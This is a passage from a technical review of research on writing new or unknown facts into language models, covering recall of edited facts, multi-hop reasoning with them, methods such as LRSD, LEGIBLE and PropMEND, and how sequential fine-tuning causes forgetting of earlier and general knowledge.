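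Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, offer a different explanation, that the model never learns the later facts well enough. Before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B already predicted later sentences better than earlier ones, even when the researchers shuffled the sentences. The preceding text makes a later fact easier to guess, which lowers the training loss and weakens the training signal for that fact.

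This also makes Zhou and colleagues' test harder to interpret. If the earlier text makes the answer easier to guess even without editing, some of the recovery may come from the text rather than from a stored fact. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the fact was stored than the experiment with capitals, where the replacement state could come from an unrelated request.

Wu and colleagues made the preceding text less useful during training by randomly shifting the positions that the model assigns to it, then removed the shifts afterwards. Without this method, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned with LoRA could reproduce its passages perfectly in response to the original prompt, but it gave the complete key phrase for only 43.8% of questions about single facts. The method raised this to 56.8%. It also increased the overlap with the correct answers in all 30 combinations of five editing methods,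 two models and three datasets, by 4.4 points on average. The models still recalled later facts less well than earlier ones.

### What to ask before calling a fact absent

A researcher should first test the model with the exact wording used in training, because failure on that wording is the best sign that training didn't work. If the model succeeds on that wording but fails on others, this suggests a problem with recall. The other tests need a comparison, because some of them make the answer easier to guess.

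| What to ask | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The same question in other forms, with different final words | Recall in the training wording |
| The question after the original text, without the answer | The model before training, given the same text |
| Whether a proposed answer is right | How often the model accepts plausible wrong answers |
| The question with the first token of the answer supplied | The same question with a plausible wrong first token |
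| The question with time to reason | Reasoning by the model before training |

Sok and colleagues compared how confidently four models continued an answer from the correct first token and from a wrong one. They chose wrong tokens that fitted the type of answer and that the model had considered about as likely as the correct one. The models continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases; chance would give 50%. So a first-token hint can reveal some stored knowledge, but many individual successes may still be guesses.

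Reasoning is especially useful for recalling rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages, but could recall only 63.3% of those without reasoning. Reasoning added 20.1 points. In *The Future of Facts*, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how many values the models produced. The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning.

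## Can the model draw conclusions from a newly written fact?

A model that has just learned a fact often can't combine it with a second one unless it writes out the intermediate step. Its success depends on which facts it already had from pretraining and how training stored the new one. Some newer training methods help a lot, though mostly when the new fact leads to a familiar person, place or thing.

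Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the false statement that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and then asks for the official language of her country of citizenship. The question doesn't mention Latvia, so the model has to recall it from the new fact and then recall an old fact, that Latvia's official language is Latvian. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered "Latvia", stopping one step too early. After training with extra reasoning examples, it answered "Russian", the official language of her real country. Models in these experiments can usually recall each fact when asked about it separately, so unfamiliar wording is not the main problem.

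*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, an early benchmark that tests whether editing one fact also changes a model's answers about facts that follow from it. For example, if an edit changes someone's mother, the model's answer about that person's siblings may need to change too. The scores counted only cases where the edit succeeded and the model already knew the related facts. Even so, the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged just 38% to 66%, and placing the new fact in the prompt did better overall.

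Models often fail to combine even facts they learned in pretraining. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on two-hop questions with reasoning turned off. The models knew every fact involved but answered only 37% to 64% of the questions from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, they answered at least 94%. It is therefore fairer to compare a model's success at combining new facts with its success at combining facts it already had than with 100%. Retrieval avoids part of the difficulty by putting the facts in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), further training on documents brought only marginal gains on multi-hop questions.

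### When repeating the new answer is enough

A model may answer some multi-hop questions correctly without working through every step. If the new fact is the last step, the correct answer is the word the model was just trained to produce. For example, a model just trained to output "Latvia" may give that answer when asked for the citizenship of a certain Olympic champion, without identifying the champion.

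In Shi's tests on MQuAKE, fine-tuned models correctly answered 81% to 89% of two-hop questions when the new fact came second and supplied the answer. They correctly answered about 30% when the new fact came first and the answer was something the model already knew. The easier type made up 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, so the overall score mostly reflects that type. Some of the high score may come from models repeating the trained answer too readily. After fine-tuning, they correctly answered only 26% to 42% of questions about the same relation for other subjects, although they had answered all of these correctly before fine-tuning.

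*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports the same split in RippleEdits. Training all the weights of a small Llama model on each new fact raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions whose answer appears in that fact, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest. A single multi-hop score that combines both kinds of question can hide this difference.

### New facts from biomedicine and academic publishing

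*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of cases involving two new facts. It uses facts from a biomedical database and a database of academic publications. Before training, six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered at most 6% of sampled questions about these facts.

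Dai and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,000 facts at once, for 50 epochs, using only questions about single facts. One question asked which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another asked which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). They then tested chaining, their term for combining such facts, by asking which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

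In a second kind of test, called intersection, the model had to name something that two subjects share. For example, it learned that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, then had to name a carrier of both. The table shows the biomedical results, including those from self-patching, an intervention on the model's internal state.

| Model | Single facts recalled | Chaining | Chaining with self-patching | Intersection |
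|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% |

On the academic facts, the models recalled at least 97% of single facts but answered only 5% to 8% of the chaining questions. Intersection scores were high, at 93% to 98%, because the answer to the combined question is also the answer to each training question. A model that outputs "ALB" whenever a question contains "acitretin" and "carrier" will be right without comparing the two drugs. Chaining is the better test of whether the model can use one new fact to reach another.

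Chaining accuracy changed little with more facts or larger models. It stayed between 8% and 18% with anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts. Accuracy was higher when Dai and colleagues taught a model only the facts needed for one question, reaching about 30% with LoRA and about 60% in the Qwen models when they trained all the weights. But such a model was trained on only two answers, and only one of them is a drug, so it could often guess correctly by picking the answer of the right type.

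In these small runs, the model usually learned to combine the facts several epochs after it learned to recall them, if it did so at all. With LoRA, the delay was about 5 to 6 epochs. Stopping training as soon as the model can recall the facts may therefore be too early, although most LoRA runs still had not learned to combine them after 30 epochs.

### Moving an internal state to another layer

Dai and colleagues used self-patching to test whether the missing information was somewhere in the model. They ran the fine-tuned model on a chaining question and saved its internal state at the name of the first entity ("embryo" in the example) at one layer. Then they ran the same question again, replaced the state at that name in another layer with the saved one, and let the model continue. They tried every combination of source and target layer.

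Saving a model's internal state as it read a question and placing that state in a different layer raised chaining accuracy to between 2.2 and 6.2 times its original level. The procedure adds no outside information, since the saved state comes from the same model reading the same question. The most useful states came from early or late layers and worked when placed in the middle layers. States placed in late layers didn't help, probably because the model was by then forming its answer at the end of the question.

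The timing fits this account. Before the model had memorised the facts, moving states rarely helped. In the small runs that eventually succeeded, some move restored the answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of Llama 3.1 8B runs and 63% of Qwen2.5 7B runs, compared with only 12% and 5% in which the models could answer without a move. So the model often contains the necessary information before it can use it. Dai and colleagues suggest that training then stalls because the model already answers the single-fact questions correctly, which leaves almost no error to drive further changes.

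The accuracy with self-patching is an upper limit that a user could not obtain in practice. Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any combination of layers gave the right answer, so they needed the answer to choose the combination. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers, which gives 36 × 36 = 1,296 attempts per question, so some successes may be luck.

To check for luck, they inserted states from unrelated questions. Accuracy in the 3B model rose from 11.4% to 18.4%, far less than the 54.2% with its own states. But the check allowed only one attempt per layer, or 36 in total, so it probably understates the role of luck. A more convincing comparison used small runs in which Qwen2.5 7B had memorised the facts but never combined them. Moving the state at the entity's name recovered 64% of the answers, while moving the state at a random token recovered 14%, a larger gap than luck alone would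 produce.

The results suggest that much of the information is present but in the wrong place for the next step. They don't show that it is present for every failed question, because about half or more of the chaining questions remained unanswered even with the best moves.

### Building the move into training

If the useful state is in the wrong layer, training could try to put it in the right one. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, a method they call layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD):

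loss = answer loss + λ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

h_mid and h_late are the states at the first entity's name halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers. The penalty pulls h_mid towards h_late, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Training still uses only single-fact questions, and using the model doesn't require moving any states.

| Model | Chaining after ordinary fine-tuning | Chaining with LRSD |
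|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons (four models with three random seeds each), with relative gains of about 95% for Qwen and 20% for Llama, but the models still failed on more than four fifths of the questions. Recall of single facts stayed at about 98%.

A pilot experiment also complicates the explanation that facts get stuck in late layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The late state therefore doesn't have to be the target, so the gain isn't specific evidence for that explanation. This fits the finding that early states can also help when moved.

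Shi tested LRSD on questions that combine one new fact with one from pretraining. Its accuracy was 11% to 25%, compared with about 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. Depending on the model, LRSD also preserved only 7% to 55% of previously correct answers to unrelated questions, compared with 65% to 83% for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi trained on one edit at a time, so a different setting may explain part of the contrast, but LRSD is not yet a general remedy.

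### Which of the two facts was already known

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) showed in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that combining two facts is harder when both are new. They invented 693 sets of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 sets, the training data also included a question that required combining the facts, which gave the models plenty of practice at the task. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 sets.

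The models had learned the individual facts, and they did well when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to name the city immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. It rose above chance if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues then taught Llama 3 8B facts that linked invented people to real things. For example, they taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned who created Scala in pretraining. It now answered about 20% of the questions directly, compared with about 65% when the question named the language. An invented subject therefore doesn't prevent the model from drawing conclusions, as long as the new fact links the subject to something familiar. This agrees with Onoe and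 colleagues' example, in which ROME failed only when both the person and the company were unfamiliar.

The model may fail because the facts are stored in the wrong order across its layers. To combine two facts in a single pass, it must look up the first before it reaches the layers that hold the second. If facts ended up in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues enforced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. Accuracy remained at chance, so order can't be the only problem.

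Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The training data included each individual fact, along with questions that combined some of them. The models could answer a new combined question if its second fact had already been part of a combined question in training. Otherwise they failed, however well they had learned that fact.

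When such a model learns a fact in isolation, its lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers learn only to output it. In a combined question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they have not been trained to do. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on single facts, supplied as internal states rather than words. The model then did substantially better on the questions it had previously failed.

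This could explain why Balesni and colleagues' models did better when the second fact came from pretraining. Ordinary text about Scala may have trained the model to use facts about the language after an indirect reference to it, whereas "Hay was born in Showing" appeared only as a separate fact. The symbolic models are much simpler than Llama, so this is only a plausible inference.

Weight editing has a similar weakness. AlphaEdit attaches the new fact to the subject's name. In Shi's tests, accuracy on two-hop questions was 30–58% when the edited fact came first, because the question then named its subject. When only the second fact was edited, its subject was the unnamed bridge between the two facts, and accuracy fell to 6–12%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) proposes writing the same fact into several layers, from the 5th to the 20th,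 so that at least one copy is in a suitable layer for either step.

### Writing the fact in a form that the next step can use

Shi argues that the second step works and that fine-tuning stores the first fact in the wrong form. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Latvia", but the second step needs an internal state like the one the model has when "Latvia" appears in its input.

The evidence comes from 213 questions in which the first fact was new and the second came from pretraining. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered about 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. With their original facts, they answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions correctly. Extra reasoning examples hardly helped. The models scored 27% to 34% with CaKE, a method in which another model writes practice questions for each edit.

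Shi then looked at the state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". In Qwen2.5-7B, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of cases before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. When Shi replaced this state with the one produced by reading the new entity's name, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from at most 28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

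Unlike self-patching, this replacement supplies the bridge from outside. It shows that the model can carry out the second step when given a suitable bridge, but it isn't evidence that the first fact was already stored elsewhere in the model.

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds the following term to the usual loss:

‖h(phrase) − h(entity)‖² / ‖h(entity)‖².

The first state comes from the model being trained, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. The second comes from the original model when it reads "This is about Latvia". Another term keeps the states for a few other people from changing, so that the model doesn't treat them as Latvian too. Training uses no multi-hop questions.

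With LEGIBLE, the models answered 62% to 71% of the 213 questions correctly, more than they did with their original facts. The scoring was lenient, because an answer passed if the correct name appeared anywhere in either of two short replies. When replies that also named the bridge or the old answer were rejected, LEGIBLE fell to between 45% and 53% but kept its lead over ordinary fine-tuning, which fell to between 11% and 21%.

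The method also worked with invented people. On questions like the one about Scala, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the real entity was named. But the new fact has to lead to an entity the model already knows. For an invented country, the phrase "This is about" followed by its name would produce an internal state with little useful information for the next step, so training would have no good target.

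### Training a network to write usable facts

PropMEND, a method by Liu and colleagues, learns from examples how to write a fact into a model's weights so that the model can draw conclusions from it. It extends MEND, which trains a separate network to transform fine-tuning gradients. These gradients specify how each weight should change to make the text of the new fact more likely.

During preparation, the separate network receives the gradient for a new fact and changes it. The altered gradient produces an edited model, which then has to answer questions that depend on the fact without simply repeating it. If the answers are wrong, training adjusts the separate network. The loss has the form

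−(c/P) Σ log p_edited(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL(p_original ‖ p_edited),

where the P questions qᵢ have the answers aᵢ, and c is a constant. The second term, measured on unrelated questions, discourages other changes to the model. Once the network is ready, it needs only the text of a new fact. MEND uses paraphrases instead of such questions, and the difference is crucial: in one version of PropMEND, going back to paraphrases cut accuracy from 56.7% to 10.6%.

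On RippleEdits questions whose answer isn't stated in the new fact, PropMEND raised a small Llama model's score from 9.2% to 22.4%. The next-best method that changes weights reached 12.7%, and placing the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. Many of the questions are about obscure entities, so the model often lacked the other fact needed to answer. For example, a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister still can't name the prime minister's siblings if it hasn't learned who Starmer's siblings are.

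Liu and colleagues therefore built a dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, around familiar entities. In one example, an invented person, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, lived in South Korea and retired to China. The questions ask for things like the currency of the country where he was born. Beforehand, they trained the model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on 500 questions about the real entities to make sure it had the facts needed for the second step. The table shows how PropMEND performed when the real entities, or the relations in the second step, were missing from the separate network's training.

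| Test questions | Before the edit | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| Unseen entities | 6.8% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| Unseen relations | 10.5% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Both unseen | 9.1% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

The larger version had about 20 times as many parameters in the separate network and 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000. It was almost perfect on familiar material but no better than the smaller version when both entities and relations were unseen. The separate network may have learned specific connections, such as that someone born in the United States should be linked to the dollar, and written them into the model along with the new fact. That would help only with connections that appeared in its training. By contrast, with the fact in the prompt, accuracy fell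 only from 63.1% to 51.9%.

PropMEND still beat every other weight-changing method in the comparison on all four sets, so some of what it learned carries over. But Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and the separate network is at least as large as the model it edits. A developer would also have to train it on questions similar to those users will ask.

### Extending a pattern to other subjects

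Drawing a conclusion can also mean noticing a pattern and applying it to something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested when models can do this with facts learned in pretraining.

Researchers took an existing relation, such as the one between a place and its continent, and gave each answer an arbitrary animal label. Europe might be labeled "crab" and Asia "zebra", so Paris would go with the crab and Tokyo with the zebra. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on sentences about emblems in an invented novel, which paired some of the places with their animals but mentioned neither continents nor the rule. They then tested whether the model chose "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning text.

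Mehri and Schütze repeated this with 70 relations and eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned all its training examples, but success with new subjects varied greatly between relations. To explain the variation, they measured how easily a simple classifier could read the original answer from the model before fine-tuning.

For each subject, the researchers recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the name and reduced it to 16 numbers. They then trained a linear classifier, which scores each possible answer by adding up weighted inputs, to predict the continent from those numbers, and tested it only on subjects it hadn't been trained on. Across relations, how well the classifier predicted the answer correlated with later success at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model, which accounts for about 76% to 85% of the variation in success.

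The model's recall of the original facts predicted success less well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Relations that a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable, which partly explains these correlations. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in text, linear readability still correlated with success at 0.70 to 0.82.

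A small example shows why recall isn't enough for a model to draw conclusions from a new fact. Suppose the model represents Paris as (1, 0.2), Munich as (1, −0.3) and Tokyo as (−1, 0.1), where the first coordinate separates Europe from Asia. Fine-tuning can teach "Paris goes with crab" by linking "crab" to a high first coordinate, and Munich then gets the same label. Now suppose the three cities are instead (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model may still recall each city's continent by looking it up separately, but linking "crab" to Paris's first coordinate doesn't affect Munich, because the two cities share no nonzero coordinate.

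Mehri and Schütze call a fact active in a given task if new learning can build on it, and inert if the model can recall it but new learning can't build on it. The models' mistakes are consistent with the correlations. The classifier's three top choices for a subject accounted for 21.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled those answers. The original model's three top choices accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So the fine-tuned models partly followed the same structure as the classifier, even when they chose the wrong continent.

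The evidence is correlational, since nobody made a relation more readable and then checked whether learning improved. The task was also easier than open-ended use, because the scoring considered only the labels in the relation and each relation had at least 25 training subjects. Most importantly, the task used subjects that the model had already learned something about in pretraining. The model can't read an invented town's continent from its name. Before a pattern could extend to that town, training would have to teach the model where the town is, and the model would have to represent that location the same way it represents the location of Paris or Munich.

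## What happens to older knowledge when unknown facts are written in?

Writing unknown facts into a model can make it forget facts added earlier, give more wrong answers in general, or bring up a new fact where it doesn't belong. The unfamiliarity of the facts contributes to these problems, but the way the model trains on them often matters more. For example, after learning the same twenty invented facts, a model could answer 1% or 46% of questions about facts added earlier, depending on the training text.

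### Twenty facts, one after another

Most of the experiments so far taught a model all its new facts together, or only a single fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA and merged it into the model's weights before training the next. Most of the facts conflict with general knowledge. For example, one was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C.

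One study compared two kinds of training text. Repeated-statement training repeats one sentence stating the fact, in two fixed formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different texts about the fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the common belief it contradicts.

Training on repeated statements and training on varied examples have different effects even when only one fact is added. If asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model that replies only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes a lenient grader but fails a strict one, which requires an answer to the question. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. Training on 24 recall questions and paraphrases that didn't work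 out the fact's consequences still cut the gap to about 5 points, so the varied texts don't have to contain the conclusions.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which the model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. The training text can come from the copy (off-policy) or from the model being trained (on-policy). The table gives strict accuracy on questions about the first 19 facts after the model learned the twentieth.

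| Training used for every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

All the distillation runs used the same varied prompts as the last row, so training on the model's own text helped, but training directly on good answers helped more. A second set of invented facts showed a similar difference between repeated statements (2.9%) and varied examples (36.8%).

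The facts were equally unfamiliar in every row, so unfamiliarity can't explain the differences between rows. The variety of the text may explain only part of them. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. They also had no sequence of familiar facts for comparison, so unfamiliarity, or the conflict with general knowledge, could still account for some of the loss that remained with varied examples.

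### Later training matters more than the first lesson

A fact might survive later training because the model learned it well or because that training did little damage. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model and then ten others, choosing the training text for the first fact independently of the text for the later ones. They repeated this for 24 first facts, with three random seeds each.

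| First fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised strict accuracy on questions about the first fact by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Switching the first fact to varied examples changed it by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a developer can't protect a fact just by teaching it with varied examples, because a later series of updates that lacks them can make the fact unusable.

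A test after the first fact may still give some warning of poor retention later. Across 15 combinations of training text, method and choice of weights, those with a larger gap between lenient and strict scores after one fact generally retained less after twenty (rank correlation −0.68).

### Keeping the updates apart

Another possible cause of forgetting is that successive LoRA updates respond to the same directions in the model's internal state and so interfere with one another. O-LoRA adds a penalty that pushes each new update towards directions the earlier ones don't use. O'Neill and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The penalty reduced it from 0.0076 to 0.0029, but accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts hardly changed (46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it).

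There was very little overlap to remove. The internal states of Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions, and two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by about

16/2,560 ≈ 0.006

on this scale. The ordinary updates were thus already almost as separate as random ones, and most of the forgetting must have another cause. This agrees with what Sun, Miller and colleagues found for absurd claims, whose weight changes were almost at right angles to those from ordinary fine-tuning.

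### Is a forgotten fact erased?

A model that fails every question about a fact may still contain traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact rose when the model learned the fact, and how much of that gain remained later. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact at the end of the sequence. In these cases, the median share of the gain that remained was 69%.

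Measuring retention in log-probability makes it look a little more complete than it is. Suppose learning a fact raises the log-probability of its sentence by 10, which makes the sentence about 22,000 times as likely. If 69% of that gain remains, the sentence is still about 1,000 times as likely as before training, but about 22 times less likely than just after training.

The wrong answers also suggest that facts learned later interfered with recall of earlier ones. About 69% of the wrong answers (225 of 327) contained material from a later fact. For example, the model might answer a question about Zorvathine with a more recent fact about something else. After training on varied examples, the models correctly answered 77% of questions about applying or combining the twenty facts when the facts were in the prompt, compared with about 46% from their weights alone. So they could still use most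 of the facts but often failed to recall them.

This is good evidence of a recall problem, but weaker evidence that the facts are recoverable. The measure uses only one sentence per fact, and later training on similar sentences may help keep that sentence's probability high. The researchers also didn't restore the forgotten answers by changing the model's internal state, which Jang and colleagues did with the invented capitals.

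*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studied transformers trained from scratch on synthetic facts. As the models learned new facts, their recall of some old ones collapsed and then recovered without intervention, even though the old facts never reappeared in the training text. Recall then declined again, more slowly. The paper attributes the collapse to a shift common to all the new facts, and the slow decline to changes specific to each fact. Removing the common shift eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, so a developer can't count on recall recovering by itself.

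*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on text that left out some rules of an artificial grammar soon stopped following those rules, but their internal representations of the rules lasted much longer.

### How many facts before other abilities suffer?

Pletenev and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 3,000 unknown facts with a rank-1 LoRA. They measured the effect on the model's other abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Before training, the model scored 67.7% on MMLU and 38.2% on the version of TruthfulQA with one right option.

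| Unknown facts | MMLU, unknown facts only | MMLU, plus 10 known facts each | MMLU, plus 10 paraphrases each | TruthfulQA, unknown facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 65.3% | 62.4% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 66.0% | 65.8% | 66.8% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 66.3% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 64.9% | 55.4% | 56.6% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 57.9% | 55.4% | 44.1% | 29.4% |

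There is no clear number of unknown facts at which performance starts to fall. On MMLU, training on ten unknown facts lowered performance more than training on 100. When the model was trained on ten unknown facts and few or no known ones, it often repeated the same few answers. It named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times in reply to a large set of questions, and the number of different answers it gave fell by about half.

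The damage depends on more than the number of unknown facts. When Pletenev and colleagues added 5,000 known examples to 500 unknown ones, the MMLU score fell to 55.4%, lower than the 57.9% with 3,000 unknown facts alone. This suggests that the amount of training is part of the problem, perhaps made worse by their high learning rate. But adding fewer known facts, one for each of the 3,000 unknown ones, raised the score to 62.3%. They didn't train on known facts alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from the facts being unfamiliar.

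Paraphrases also had mixed effects. With 10 to 500 unknown facts, adding ten paraphrases of each kept the TruthfulQA score at 33% to 34%, several points higher than without them. But with 3,000 facts, adding paraphrases gave the lowest MMLU score in the table.

The model also declined to answer about 15% of some 21,000 questions before training, but almost none after learning ten or more unknown facts. Every training example contained an answer, which probably taught the model always to give one. Unfamiliarity is not the main cause, because training on a single unknown fact mixed with ten known ones reduced the refusals from 3,189 to zero. Zucchet and colleagues found that models are overconfident about unfamiliar people, which would make always answering more harmful.

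The varied examples protected earlier facts but not general abilities. After O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty facts this way, its score on 100 mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

Losses can be larger still when a model learns facts in sequence. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. Its score on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions, fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. They also tested a model with a memory layer, which holds a million small sets of weights and uses only a few for each token. They updated only the sets that the model used often for the new fact and rarely for ordinary text. The score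 fell by 11%, although the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

These were real trivia facts, so severe forgetting can occur without invented names. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the memory model had a different architecture and did best with a different optimiser, but the memory model still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimiser. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

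### Which old answers go wrong

Gekhman and colleagues showed that wrong answers increase as a model learns unknown facts, and that training on known facts alone does little harm. Kaplan and colleagues asked why unknown facts do this damage. If the cause were a habit of answering questions beyond the model's knowledge, any unknown fact should be harmful. If the weights were running out of room, the damage should grow with the number of facts, regardless of the names in them.

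Some of the invented places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every place's country in both cases. With 1 million name-like places, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the loss was never more than 4 points.

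The loss depends more on how closely a new name resembles the names of things the model already knows than on how unfamiliar it is. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the loss, because random identifiers are at least as unfamiliar as "Bergadena". Kaplan and colleagues confirmed this by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of random identifiers. They used the original model's internal states to measure similarity to real cities, then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

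| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory much like the one behind ROME, in which each subject has a key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of an answer y for Milan by

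η⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ρ.

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the direction in the model's output that favours answer y, ū is the average of these directions under the model's current prediction, and ρ is the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. The first part sets how strongly training pushes towards Greece, and ρ sets how much of that push reaches Milan. If the push is strong enough, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" as the answer for Milan. Under this theory, the random part of the disturbance from M new facts grows roughly with the square root of the product of M and the average squared overlap. Halving the overlap would therefore allow four times as many facts for the same random disturbance. The theory is only meant to predict which facts cause more forgetting, not exactly how much.

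Changing the training method can prevent most of the damage. Kaplan and colleagues did this by penalizing changes in the model's answer probabilities. Penalizing changes to the weights did not help much unless the penalty was so strong that the model learned fewer new facts. The penalty on answer probabilities also helped in training on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where accuracy on old facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 points under standard fine-tuning.

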